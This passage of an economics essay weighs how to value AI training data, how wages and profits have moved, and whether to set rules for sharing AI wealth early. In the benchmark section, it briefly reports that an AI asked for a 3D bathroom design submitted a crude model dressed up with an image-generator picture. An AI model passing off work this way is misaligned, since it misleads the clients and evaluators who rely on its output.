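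Kandpal and Raffel treat their estimate as a cautious guide to what labs owe, but replacement cost measures the effort behind a dataset much better than it measures the dataset's value to a lab. A lab that had to commission its text would buy much less of it. It wouldn't order a hundred explanations of how to repair the same boiler, even though each takes as long to write as the first. The same text can also train every lab's models, so no lab would need to bear the whole cost. And most people who wrote for the web did so for their own reasons, long before a lab copied their work.

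### What labs have agreed to pay

Actual deals would be better evidence if their terms were public, but 57 of the 73 data deals that Jia and colleagues collected have no disclosed amount. The other 16 total $677 million, about 7% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73 deals, and news was the most common purchase.

Some individual prices are known. OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp about $250 million over five years, and Google pays Reddit $60 million a year. By early 2024, Reddit had made $203 million from licences and paid nothing to the people who wrote the posts. Six of the 73 deals share revenue with creators, and the only public figure among those six is $2,500.

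These prices reflect more than how useful the text is. A publisher may also be selling fresh articles, the right to quote them in answers, and a promise not to sue. Jia and colleagues note that several deals were litigated, so the threat of a lawsuit probably affected the price. A ruling that labs may train on published text without permission would lower the price of an archive, even though the text would be just as useful.

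Many of the deals also pay a flat fee, so a newspaper gets the same amount even if a model trained on its archive earns ten times what the lab expected.

### Meta's discount

Meta has put a public price on a different kind of data. Customers of its Muse Spark model get what Meta's developer page *Models* calls "heavily discounted pricing" if they let Meta train on what they send to the model and what it writes back. The table uses the prices per million tokens in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*. Cached input is text the model has recently processed and can reuse, such as the earlier part of a long session.

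| | Standard price | Price with training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1.25 | $0.10 | $1.15 |
| Cached input | $0.15 | $0.002 | $0.148 |
| Output | $4.25 | $0.20 | $4.05 |

The investor Tunguz treats the discount as the value Meta places on the data. He assumes 30 input tokens for each output token and arrives at $1.24 per million tokens. But he leaves out caching. A coding agent repeatedly sends the model the same files, so much of its input is cached. If 27 of the 30 input tokens are cached, the average discount falls to 37 cents per million. Meta learns little from seeing the same file again, though, so it may make more sense to spread the whole discount over the three new input tokens and the one output token, which gives $2.87 per million.

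Even a figure that handled caching correctly might reflect Meta's competition with its rivals more than the value of its customers' data. In July 2026, before the cheaper tier existed, Peers described Meta's apparent plan to subsidise its new model and win customers from other labs in *Meta Finds a New Way to Spend a Fortune on AI*. Siegler sees the later discount in much the same way in *If You're Not Paying for the Tokens*. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more users, and Meta can offer a low price sooner than a better product.

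Siegler also points out that the discounted price is roughly what the Chinese company DeepSeek charges, as little as 18 cents per million output tokens. A customer choosing between DeepSeek and Meta's cheaper tier therefore gets almost nothing extra for the data. Meta also doesn't give up $4.05 of revenue on a customer who would never have paid the standard price. Part of the discount compensates for worse service, since LiteLLM's *Day 0 support* lists a limit of 100 requests a minute on the cheaper tier and 3,000 on the standard one.

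The data could also be worth much more than the discount. InternetUA's *Дані користувачів замість повної оплати* (2026) quotes the developer Mario Zechner, who says coding agents improved so much in 2025 because Anthropic kept people's Claude Code sessions by default and trained on them. If he is right, the sessions were extremely valuable together, though Anthropic didn't need any one customer's. Tunguz estimates that specialist firms charge $5 to $50 for an expert's worked example, while a customer's session of 3,000 tokens costs Meta about 0.4 cents in lost revenue. The expert's example comes with a check that it is right, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

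Customers who accept the offer value their privacy at less than the discount, and those who refuse value privacy and the higher limits at more than the discount. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told reporters that large companies choose expensive plans to protect their data. Meta may therefore get many hobby projects but very little of the corporate work it most wants to learn from.

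### Data in the national accounts

Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026) estimate in *The Missing Value of Data* that the total value of data is about 1.5% of gross domestic product (GDP), or $450 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's. They infer how much data a firm has from how accurately it forecasts its own revenue, on the theory that a firm with better data makes fewer expensive mistakes.

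In his *Comment on "The Missing Value of Data"*, the economist John Fernald (2026) admires the method but would cut the result from 1.5% of GDP to about 0.5%. Bhutani and colleagues estimate that firms' unrecorded investment in data is worth 0.75% of GDP, then double that figure by assuming that consumers receive unrecorded benefits of the same value in exchange for their data. Fernald gives the example of a pharmacy that gives a second $10 bottle of shampoo free to anyone who uses a discount card. The pharmacy gets the customer's data, and the statistics correctly record two bottles at $5 each, so no consumption is missing. The same should be true of Meta's discount if statisticians record the tokens at the price customers pay.

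Fernald thinks the measured half is also too high, because Bhutani and colleagues compare each firm's forecast with one based only on the previous year's revenue. Most firms issued their 2008 forecasts between January and March of that year, when public figures for retail sales and employment were already falling. The firms look well informed in the study partly because they already knew this public information.

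His larger reservation is that the study leaves out data as an input to production. Google's data is valuable mainly because Google's products run on it, and only slightly because it helps Google predict its own revenue. The text that trains a language model is also valuable mainly as an input, so we can learn very little about AI from the 1.5%. Fernald cites another estimate, by José Bayoán Santiago Calderón of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, that databases firms build for their own use would add about 3% to GDP. Those databases are closer to the data AI companies use, but the estimate is based on what they cost to build, which is also the weakness of Kandpal and Raffel's estimate.

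### What each figure could justify paying

Suppose the programmer's fifteen years of forum answers come to a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. The table applies the main figures to those answers. The last row uses the roughly $3,000 that Anthropic paid for each pirated book and assumes that a book has 100,000 tokens.

| Measure | Her million tokens |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Almost nothing, if other answers cover the same ground |
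| Meta's discount | $1 to $4 |
| Rewriting at the minimum wage | About $1,600 |
| Experts' worked examples | $1,700 to $17,000 |
| Anthropic's settlement with authors | About $30,000 |

A lab could reasonably use leave-one-out to decide whether her answers are worth buying separately. But the result would be a poor reason to pay all the forum's members nothing, since losing every answer at once could do the model real harm. Once a lab and a group of contributors have agreed on a total, Data Shapley and the marketplace rules can help the group split it, but they can't justify the total itself.

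A lab should pay no more for her answers than it would cost to commission new ones. The minimum-wage figure is much too low for that limit, because nobody could hire good programmers to write at full typing speed for $3.85 an hour. Experts' rates are a better guide, but only for answers a lab would have ordered. Neither figure means that a lab owes her for work she did years ago for other reasons.

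Licensing deals are good evidence of what a lab will pay an owner who can withhold data or sue. The company that runs her forum may be able to do so, but she gave up most of her power to refuse when she accepted its terms. The $30,000 is an even weaker guide to what a lab would pay her, because it was the price of settling a piracy claim, and she posted her answers for others to reuse.

Meta's discount could be a fair offer to someone deciding whether to share next month's work, if they could also afford the standard price. It can't show what a lab should pay for text it has already copied, because the writers never had the choice to keep that text private. The national-accounts estimate might persuade a government that its statistics miss something, but it wouldn't justify paying the programmer anything, because it measures how well companies predict their own sales.

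## What wages, profits and prices show so far

National statistics show little about the value of data, but they record how income is divided between workers and owners. In the United States, workers' share is the lowest on record. AI's role in that is harder to determine, because the share has been falling since about 2000.

### The labour share

The usual American measure of labour's share divides the pay and benefits of people who work in private business outside farming by what those businesses produce. It leaves out government, charities and households, so it covers about three quarters of the economy. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), labour's share was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A month earlier, the Bureau had put the same quarter at 53.0%, so small quarterly movements don't mean much.

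A broader measure, employees' pay as a share of all income in the economy, was 49.6% in the third quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

On the business measure, labour's share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*) to 55.3% at the start of 2025 (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026). About three quarters of the fall since 2000 therefore came before 2025, when AI could do very little office work unsupervised.

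The recent part of the fall depends partly on two growth rates. If the prices businesses charge rise as fast as consumer prices, then

Growth in labour's share ≈ growth in real hourly pay − growth in output per hour

Over the year to the third quarter, real hourly pay rose 0.7% and output per hour rose 2.4%, which implies that labour's share shrank by about 1.7%, or 0.9 percentage points. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that this pattern can continue, with further automation raising average wages while lowering labour's share. But automation need not be the cause, because labour's share also falls whenever prices rise faster than pay, as econjared points out in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* Business prices probably did rise faster than consumer prices, because labour's share has actually fallen by about 1.7 percentage points a year since the start of 2025,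 nearly twice as fast as the pay and output figures imply.

Tariffs also complicate the figures. Suppose a business produces $100 of goods and pays its workers $54. A new tariff raises the price of the same goods to $102, and the extra $2 goes to the government. Labour's share falls from 54% to 53%, although the owners gain nothing. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, corrected for the recent surge in tariffs and found no fall in labour's share in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

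Duties can't explain why profits have risen, though. *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (Baker, 2026) puts after-tax corporate profits at 12.2% of gross domestic product in the third quarter, up from 10.7% at the end of 2024 and 5.8% in 2000. Lower taxes could account for some of the increase, but International Business Times reports that domestic profits before tax also rose, by 23.4%. If Prakken is also right, some of the gain must have come at the expense of other income, such as interest.

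The recent fall in labour's share could also be part of the ordinary business cycle. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, compared how the share moved after unemployment reached its low point in each cycle. Before 2000, the share typically jumped in a recession, declined modestly and then levelled off, and its path since the pandemic looks similar. If the business cycle is the whole explanation, the share should soon stop falling.

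### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records are more detailed than national totals. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used them to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do. Bookkeepers and receptionists rank high, and construction workers rank low.

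Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by 4% in the most exposed occupations, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of the exposed young workers is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 is about 0.81). There is no comparable gap among older workers.

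Firms mostly created the gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The losses are largest in occupations where people tend to have Claude do whole tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Base pay has hardly changed, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) doubt that AI is responsible. They argue, according to EIG's *Looking for the Ladder*, that the damage came from the sharp rise in interest rates that began in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the estimated decline for the most exposed young workers barely changed, from 17.9 percentage points to 17.8. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. The test isn't conclusive, because the measure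 of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods.

Education is a more serious problem, because adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the decline, to about 9 points. The adjustment might remove the effect of something else that hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. It might also remove part of AI's own effect, since language models are especially good at what people learn from textbooks.

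The gap is also much smaller in a large government survey than in the payroll data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell behind by 2.2 points in the survey and 13.2 points in the payroll data. The survey's margin of error runs from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 1.1, which is consistent with no effect or a fairly large one.

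Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would explain little of the fall in labour's share. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and just over half of them were in exposed jobs. The missing jobs therefore amount to about 1% of employment. If machines now did all that work, labour's share would be roughly half a percentage point lower assuming average pay, and the drop would be smaller than that because young people earn less than average.

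Layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs, because they miss people whom firms never hired and the count depends on which layoffs employers choose to blame on AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI and 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres, though those jobs will last only until construction ends. Goldman expects firms to go on hiring and firing very little for another year, and regards the wave of AI layoffs as delayed (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). Sceptics of this forecast reply that managers often keep people for reasons that have little to do with output.

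### Faster work and company profits

AI has sped up individual tasks. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) describes an experiment in which 453 professionals did writing tasks, some with access to ChatGPT. Those with access finished in 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% better. In a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at one company, agents solved 15% more problems per hour with AI assistance, and the least experienced improved most.

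The customer-support study's finding that AI helps beginners most is compatible with falling employment among young people, because the study measured people who already had the job. A company whose agents work 15% faster can answer the same number of calls with 13% fewer agents, and the easiest way to cut the number is to stop hiring. It could also answer more calls or raise pay, so the study can't show who gets the gain. Freelancers have had less protection than existing employees. Marciniak cites research which found that freelancers whose work text and image models can do lost both jobs and earnings after the models came out, even if their past ratings were excellent.

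The time AI saves on individual tasks is hard to see in national productivity figures. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, against an average of 2.2% since 1947. If AI made a tenth of all work 15% faster, and nothing else delayed that work, output per hour would rise once, by about 1.3%. Spread over several years, that gain would be hard to distinguish from the usual fluctuations. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, but that figure was revised up from a first estimate of 3.6%.

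Most companies that buy AI don't seem to be earning more from it either. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo found "zero financial payoff" outside the big technology companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). An older study, which Marciniak also cites, found that sales and employment grew faster at American firms that invested more in AI, mostly large ones. But growing firms can afford more AI, so the investment may not have caused the growth.

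Flat profits at companies that buy AI could mean that AI saves them little, or that competition makes them pass the savings on to customers, as people who trust markets expect. Economists could tell which by comparing prices in industries that use a lot of AI with prices in industries that don't.

### What owners have earned and what they expect

Baker's figures by industry come closest to measuring what AI's suppliers have earned. Between 2019 and the second quarter of 2026, profits rose by 303% in computers and electronics, which includes chips, and by 270% in the information industry, while the economy grew by 53.5% in dollar terms. But profits also rose by 292% in chemicals, which is largely drugs, and by 590% in fossil fuels, so a large increase doesn't prove that AI caused it.

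Some of the chip makers' income also depends on investors' expectations, since investors paid more than half of Anthropic's bills in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, customers were paying about 97% of the company's bills, so its suppliers' earnings are now more secure, at least while customers keep buying.

The labs' market value still depends mostly on profits they are forecast to earn. Anthropic's adjusted profit is running at about $10 billion a year. To give investors an 8% return, it would eventually have to earn $80 billion a year for every $1 trillion of its market value. People who bought its shares in November 2026 were paying for future profits, which Anthropic would have to earn either by taking a larger part of its customers' gains or by serving a far larger market.

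In *AI Premium*, Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu (2026) studied such expectations across the whole stock market. They used records of 380 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They built an index of AI activity from the growth in tokens, spending and users, then measured each company's *AI beta*, which is how strongly its share price moves with that index.

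Shares in companies with high AI betas later earned higher returns. Buying them and betting against shares with low AI betas would have earned 0.64% a week before trading costs, or about 39% over a year at that rate. The effect also appears in consumer businesses and equipment-heavy industries, but not in emerging markets, including China. It is strong for customer spending on private models but absent for casual use and open models.

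These returns are changes in share prices, so they could reverse without any change in company profits. They may be a reward for holding shares that would crash if AI fell short of expectations. They may also come from a short period in which investors kept raising their expectations, in which case they won't last. And a 2% sample of OpenRouter users may not resemble the other 98%.

A crash wouldn't settle much about AI either. Marciniak recalls that American telecommunications companies raised their yearly investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion in 2002 as many of them failed. Demand for digital communication kept growing, and the later internet ran partly on the cables they had laid. AI chips lose value much faster than cables, so a crash would leave less for the next owners to use.

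### What buyers have gained

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast, by about two-hundredfold a year according to the estimate cited against Cuban's token tax. Customers who always move to the newest model save much less, because they pay about the same for better answers.

Economists can estimate the gain from a price cut without knowing what AI is worth to each customer. Suppose a firm buys 1 million tokens at $10 per million and, when the price falls to $5, buys 3 million. It gains at least $5, the saving on the first million. It gains at most $15, because it didn't buy the other 2 million at the old price, so they were worth at most $10 per million to it and it gains at most $5 on each. If demand falls steadily as the price rises, the gain is $10.

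Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million from one quarter to the next, or 3.5% of its sales. This suggests roughly how much additional consumer surplus cheaper Claude created in one quarter. The figure excludes what customers were already gaining at the old prices and what people gain from free versions, which gross domestic product largely misses. Consumer surplus could therefore be the largest of AI's benefits so far and still barely show up in the figures on wages and profits.

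### Telling the forecasts apart

The two main forecasts differ much more about an economy in which machines can do everything than about the economy of 2026. If bottlenecks protect workers, employment should be holding up, productivity growing modestly, and people who work alongside AI doing well. The evidence fits all three predictions. But it doesn't count against Trammell and Patel's forecast, because they also think machines have needed workers up to now, and they give no date for when that will end.

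The table lists measurements on which the forecasts should eventually part.

| Measurement | If bottlenecks and competition protect workers | If owners receive nearly everything | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in jobs where AI does many of the tasks | Rises for people who do the rest | Falls towards the cost of running the AI | Base pay has hardly changed |
| Real hourly pay | Keeps up with productivity over time | Falls steadily further behind | Up 0.7%, with productivity up 2.4% |
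| Profits of AI labs | Shrink as rivals catch up | Last, or pass to the owners of hardware | Anthropic makes an operating loss |
| Rent for a given AI chip | Falls as factories expand | Stays high as software multiplies | Higher than three years ago for the H100 |
| Work that involves dealing with people | Grows as owners spend more on it | Remains a small part of spending | Investors link it to gains from AI |

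The entry on pay comes from Restrepo's chapter in the volume by Agrawal and colleagues, in which wages converge on the cost of the computing power needed to replace a person. Researchers could test this now, job by job. If the cost of using AI to do a bookkeeper's work fell from $5,000 a year to $500 a year, bookkeepers' pay should follow under Restrepo's model. Steady pay in the meantime is weak evidence against the model, because employers rarely cut wages and tend to hire fewer people first. Starting pay should react sooner, but the payroll data show no clear relationship between young workers' starting pay and their exposure to AI.

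In *AI Premium*, the source of the table's last entry, occupations that involve more interaction and communication have higher AI betas, and analytical and scientific occupations have lower ones. This fits Imas's view that human contact will stay valuable. But the betas are for the shares of companies that employ these workers, so the gains could go to the companies' owners instead.

The most useful way to judge how workers as a whole are faring is to compare productivity growth with how fast labour's share is falling. With productivity rising 2.4% a year, labour's share can fall by about 1.3 percentage points a year before average real pay starts to fall. Since early 2025 it has fallen by about 1.7 points a year. Average real pay still rose slightly over the past year, which is possible because the 1.3-point limit holds only if business prices and consumer prices rise at the same rate. If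 the share kept falling faster than the limit for several years, even after correcting for tariffs and for the gap between those prices, average real pay would fall while the economy grew at an ordinary pace, which Trammell thought unlikely.

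## Whether a sudden change would close off the choices

If pay fell slowly while the economy grew, voters could respond over several elections. They could try a tax, see what it raised and change it. People who want the rules for sharing AI's gains set in advance usually expect a *discontinuity*, a change in AI ability, income or bargaining power too fast for institutions to adjust while it happens.

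### Ability, income and bargaining power

AI could improve suddenly without changing most people's incomes at first. A lab might automate its own research and build far better models within months, while hospitals and courts take years to adopt them. METR (2025) describes significant disagreement over whether AI that can automate AI research would transform the economy.

Incomes can change suddenly even when AI's abilities improve steadily. Suppose the cost of having AI do a bookkeeper's work falls by a fifth every year. Little changes while the AI costs more than the bookkeeper, but then it becomes cheaper at thousands of firms in the same year. Wealth can shift even sooner, because share prices respond to what investors expect.

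Bargaining power can disappear before jobs or pay do. If a bureau's translators threaten to strike and the owner has software that could replace them, the threat fails, even though they all still have their jobs and last year's pay. People with almost no power to strike can still have political influence, as pensioners do through their many votes.

A sudden jump in AI's abilities or in income would make the question of how to share the wealth urgent, but people who still had power could respond even after a delay. They would permanently lose their choices only if they lost that power.

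### When the state no longer needs workers

Rudolf Laine argues in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that people would lose their leverage over governments. Since the Industrial Revolution, states that wanted to be rich and strong have needed educated, healthy and fairly free people. Those people could strike, and soldiers could refuse orders. AI that did nearly all work, including the army's, would end that dependence. Governments might stay generous, but only from goodwill, and a rival state that spent the money on more AI would gain an advantage. Laine therefore favors securing generous arrangements while people still have leverage.

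In Laine's account, money would also buy more than it does now. Today a rich person who wants results has to find talented people and persuade them to help. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX existed, and SpaceX still overtook it. If the best engineer were an AI that anyone could copy for the price of the chips, whoever owned the most chips would usually win. Talented newcomers could then no longer displace those who were already rich. Laine thinks everyone else might still live comfortably on a basic income.

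Huang and Manning add in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that governments answer to citizens partly because they need their taxes. A government funded by AI's output would pay its citizens instead of taxing them, so it would have less reason to answer to them.

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander disagrees with Laine and thinks governments are fairly likely to intervene. Several AI companies might keep one another in check, so that none could overthrow an elected government. Voters who accept billionaires today for the sake of growth might also have less patience with immortal billionaires who no longer work.

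Rich countries already support many people whose labour earns little, and Trammell and Ho explain how such support could continue even if everyone lost their jobs. If one rich person evades tax, the taxes of the others pay for the courts that pursue him. The system can survive without workers as long as enough rich people expect the rest to enforce it. But by the same logic, robot owners could all donate to the public because each expected the others to punish anyone who stopped. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on such donations, since a shock or a new agreement among the owners could end them.

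Workers probably wouldn't all lose their leverage at once either. In Jones and Tonetti's two-task economy, machines do all of task A, but the people who do task B could still halt production by striking. A few thousand grid engineers might then have more leverage than millions of office workers ever had, though they might use it mainly for themselves. The leverage of police and soldiers matters most, because a government that wants to ignore an election needs their cooperation.

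Laine's argument is therefore weaker where elections are secure and the security forces are still human. Laine estimates that only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies. Elsewhere, most of people's leverage comes from being useful, and they are also the least able to get a lasting promise from their governments now.

### Agreeing before anyone has won

Another argument for acting early is that people share more readily before they know who will win. Suppose ten labs have equal chances of winning a market worth $1 trillion, and the losers get nothing. Each lab's chance is worth $100 billion on average. A contract could require the winner to put half its prize into a pool that all ten divide equally, leaving the winner with $550 billion and each loser with $50 billion. The average is still $100 billion, but no lab risks getting nothing, so a cautious lab would sign. After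 the race, signing would cost the winner $450 billion, so it would refuse.

Sharing with the public works similarly. If the winner had to give half its prize to the public, each lab that signed beforehand would give up $50 billion on average, while a known winner would give up $500 billion. The Windfall Clause relies on this difference.

The example depends heavily on the labs having equal chances of winning. A lab with a 40% chance expects $400 billion without the first contract and only $250 billion with it, so it would probably refuse the contract long before the race was over.

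The labs' shareholders may not value the insurance either, because an investor who owns shares in all ten labs earns the same whichever one wins. Founders and employees have more reason to sign, since most of their wealth is in one lab. The contract that pays the public gives the labs no insurance. Its only advantage to them is that it costs each lab less now than it would later, so they would need another reason to accept it, such as a lower risk that governments seize their assets.

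### A race to be rich in time

Delay could also be costly before transformative AI arrives. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households that know it may come but not when. On the day it comes, AI takes over all human labour, and the labour's earnings go to households according to their wealth that day. A household's share is proportional to

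(k / K)^λ

where k is its own wealth, K is average wealth, and λ is how strongly wealth counts. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share, as if the government had given each of them one AI worker. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer than its neighbour gets 10% more AI labour. If λ is 4, it gets 46% more.

Saving then earns the usual return and also improves the household's claim on AI labour. Leaving aside how much richer everyone will be by then, the second benefit of saving one more dollar is roughly

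p × λ × W / k

where p is the chance that transformative AI arrives next year and W is the present value of what the household's AI labour would earn. With a 2% chance, a λ of 1, $1 million of future earnings and $200,000 of wealth, each extra dollar of capital brings about 10 cents of additional expected value. A household won't lend that dollar at 3%, because a loan to someone else does nothing for its claim on AI labour. Interest rates have to rise until lending is as attractive as owning capital.

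Maresca uses two sets of forecasts, one based on Ajeya Cotra's and one from the forecasting site Metaculus. The Metaculus forecasts put more weight on the next few years. The table gives interest rates in the first year after households start to believe these forecasts.

| How strongly wealth counts (λ) | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
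|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Most of the increase comes as λ goes from 0 to 1, so wealth doesn't have to count for much to start the race. Households begin by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces. Because they all start equally rich and save equally, each ends up with the share it would have had anyway, after years of consuming less. Maresca calls this a form of prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if they could all agree to save less. A believable early law that gave everyone an equal share would have the same effect as such an agreement, by setting λ to 0.

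Maresca calls the saving rates extreme and expects that limits on borrowing, gradual automation and differences in belief would reduce them, so the figures aren't forecasts. Most households probably don't follow AI forecasts, so ordinary interest rates today wouldn't refute the model. The model assumes that economic growth jumps to 30% a year when transformative AI arrives, that nobody can build more AI labour, and that wealth determines who controls it. Laine and Alexander disagree about this last assumption.

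### What a stake costs later

If expectations did push interest rates to 10%, it would be expensive for a government to borrow money to buy shares in AI companies. The shares might cost more too. A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion costs $50 billion, but would cost $500 billion if the company's value rose tenfold.

But investors have also considered the tenfold rise. Suppose they see a 10% chance that the company will be worth $10 trillion and a 90% chance that it will be worth nothing. Ignoring interest, $1 trillion is a fair price for the company, and the government would be paying $50 billion for a one-in-ten chance of $500 billion. The stake would be no bargain, but it could still be good insurance for workers, as long as the government hadn't picked the wrong company.

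If the government takes the shares through a levy, the owners lose 5% of the company whether the levy comes early or late. In the later case they lose ten times as much money, but they are also ten times as rich and can spend far more on fighting the levy. The case for an early levy therefore depends more on political power than on the share price.

A government could also ask for the right to buy 5% of a company later at today's price. If a company worth $1 trillion today rose tenfold in value, the government would pay $50 billion for shares worth $500 billion. If the value never rose, the government wouldn't use the right. Existing shareholders would bear the cost, so the company would want something in return.

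### What can wait

Institutions take years to build. Alaskans created their oil fund in 1976 and received their first dividend in 1982. Norway was slower. Huang and Manning say its government claimed rights over North Sea oil when Esso struck it in 1967, but the country didn't set up its fund until 1990.

Cash payments can be much faster. In March 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic, the US Congress approved payments of up to $1,200 per adult, and the first money reached bank accounts about two weeks later. This was possible because Congress borrowed the money and the tax authority already had most people's details. People the tax authority had no records for generally waited longer.

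A government can therefore decide late how to hand out money, if it has a way to reach people and income it can still tax or borrow against. Norway took 23 years to set up its fund, but it had claimed the oil at the start. If AI wealth moved abroad or its owners became too strong to tax, even a government with an excellent payment system might have nothing to pay out. Many poor countries also lack a payment system, and building one would be useful whatever happened with AI.

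### Rules made too soon

An early promise to share the wealth helps only if it lasts. OpenAI used to cap investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, with any further profit going to its nonprofit arm. Alexander thinks this was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, and that the plan was probably to pay out most of the gains as a basic income. OpenAI then announced that it wanted a more conventional structure, and in October 2025 it completed a restructuring that removed the cap. The promise was easy to make while profits of that size seemed remote, but investors wanted to be rid of it once such profits seemed plausible.

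Personal promises are even harder to enforce. In a later essay, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander notes that Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. Alexander also thinks that only a narrow range of possible futures, between human extinction and plenty for everyone, would leave a few owners permanently in charge. He may be right, but a pledge depends on the giver still caring about strangers in a world that neither man can picture.

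Early rules can also target the wrong group. A law written in 2026 would probably target AI labs, but Growiec and colleagues expect the gains to pass eventually to the owners of hardware. Token prices are also falling, so a fixed charge per token could soon exceed the price of the token itself.

Rules could also slow growth. If a levy cut growth from 10% a year to 9%, the economy would be about 9% smaller after ten years. Suppose the levy gave the public a tenth of all income. If voters could have won the same tenth by waiting, acting early would have left the public with about 9% less money from it in the tenth year.

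Waiting also has some benefit. Trammell and Ho expect better technology to create new ways of giving people control over machines, until the range of politically possible options begins to shrink at a time nobody can predict.

Huang and Manning would start by investing in education, electricity, internet access and affordable AI tools. They compare this to the GI Bill, which gave American veterans of the Second World War access to education, housing and business loans. Such spending is easy to justify if AI remains a tool that makes people more productive. If machines end up doing all the work, training will be worth little and shares will be worth a great deal, so a country unsure which to expect has reason to pay for some training and some shares.

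### How fast AI is improving

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects, such as a floor plan or an animated advertisement, at least as well as the professional who was paid to do them. When the index came out in October 2025, the best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. Fable 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision.

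Some of the rise up to mid-2026 came from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety gave the newer models professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a second AI to criticise their drafts. It let Fable 5 spend $150 per project, three times the usual limit. Human judges still had to check the work. One AI, asked for a 3D design of a bathroom, submitted a crude 3D model along with a good-looking picture from an image generator.

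Steady progress in scores like these could cause a sudden change in freelancers' incomes. Suppose a client pays $150 for an AI attempt and hires a person if it fails. Ignoring the cost of checking, the client saves money on average when the person's fee is more than $150 divided by the AI's success rate. At a 2.5% success rate, the fee must be more than $6,000. At 15.8% the threshold is about $950, and at 40% it would be $375.

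A model's *time horizon*, as METR defines it, is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that by early March the estimated time horizon had already risen from about 5 hours to about 12 with the release of one new model, though the margin of error ran from 5 hours to 66. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

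Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts that doubling time at four months. At that pace, models would go from doing a week's work to doing a year's work in less than two years. That is well within one term of most parliaments, so even a smooth trend can move faster than a legislature does.

But progress on software may be weak evidence of progress on other work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also tested models on open-ended tasks for their November update. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the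 standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

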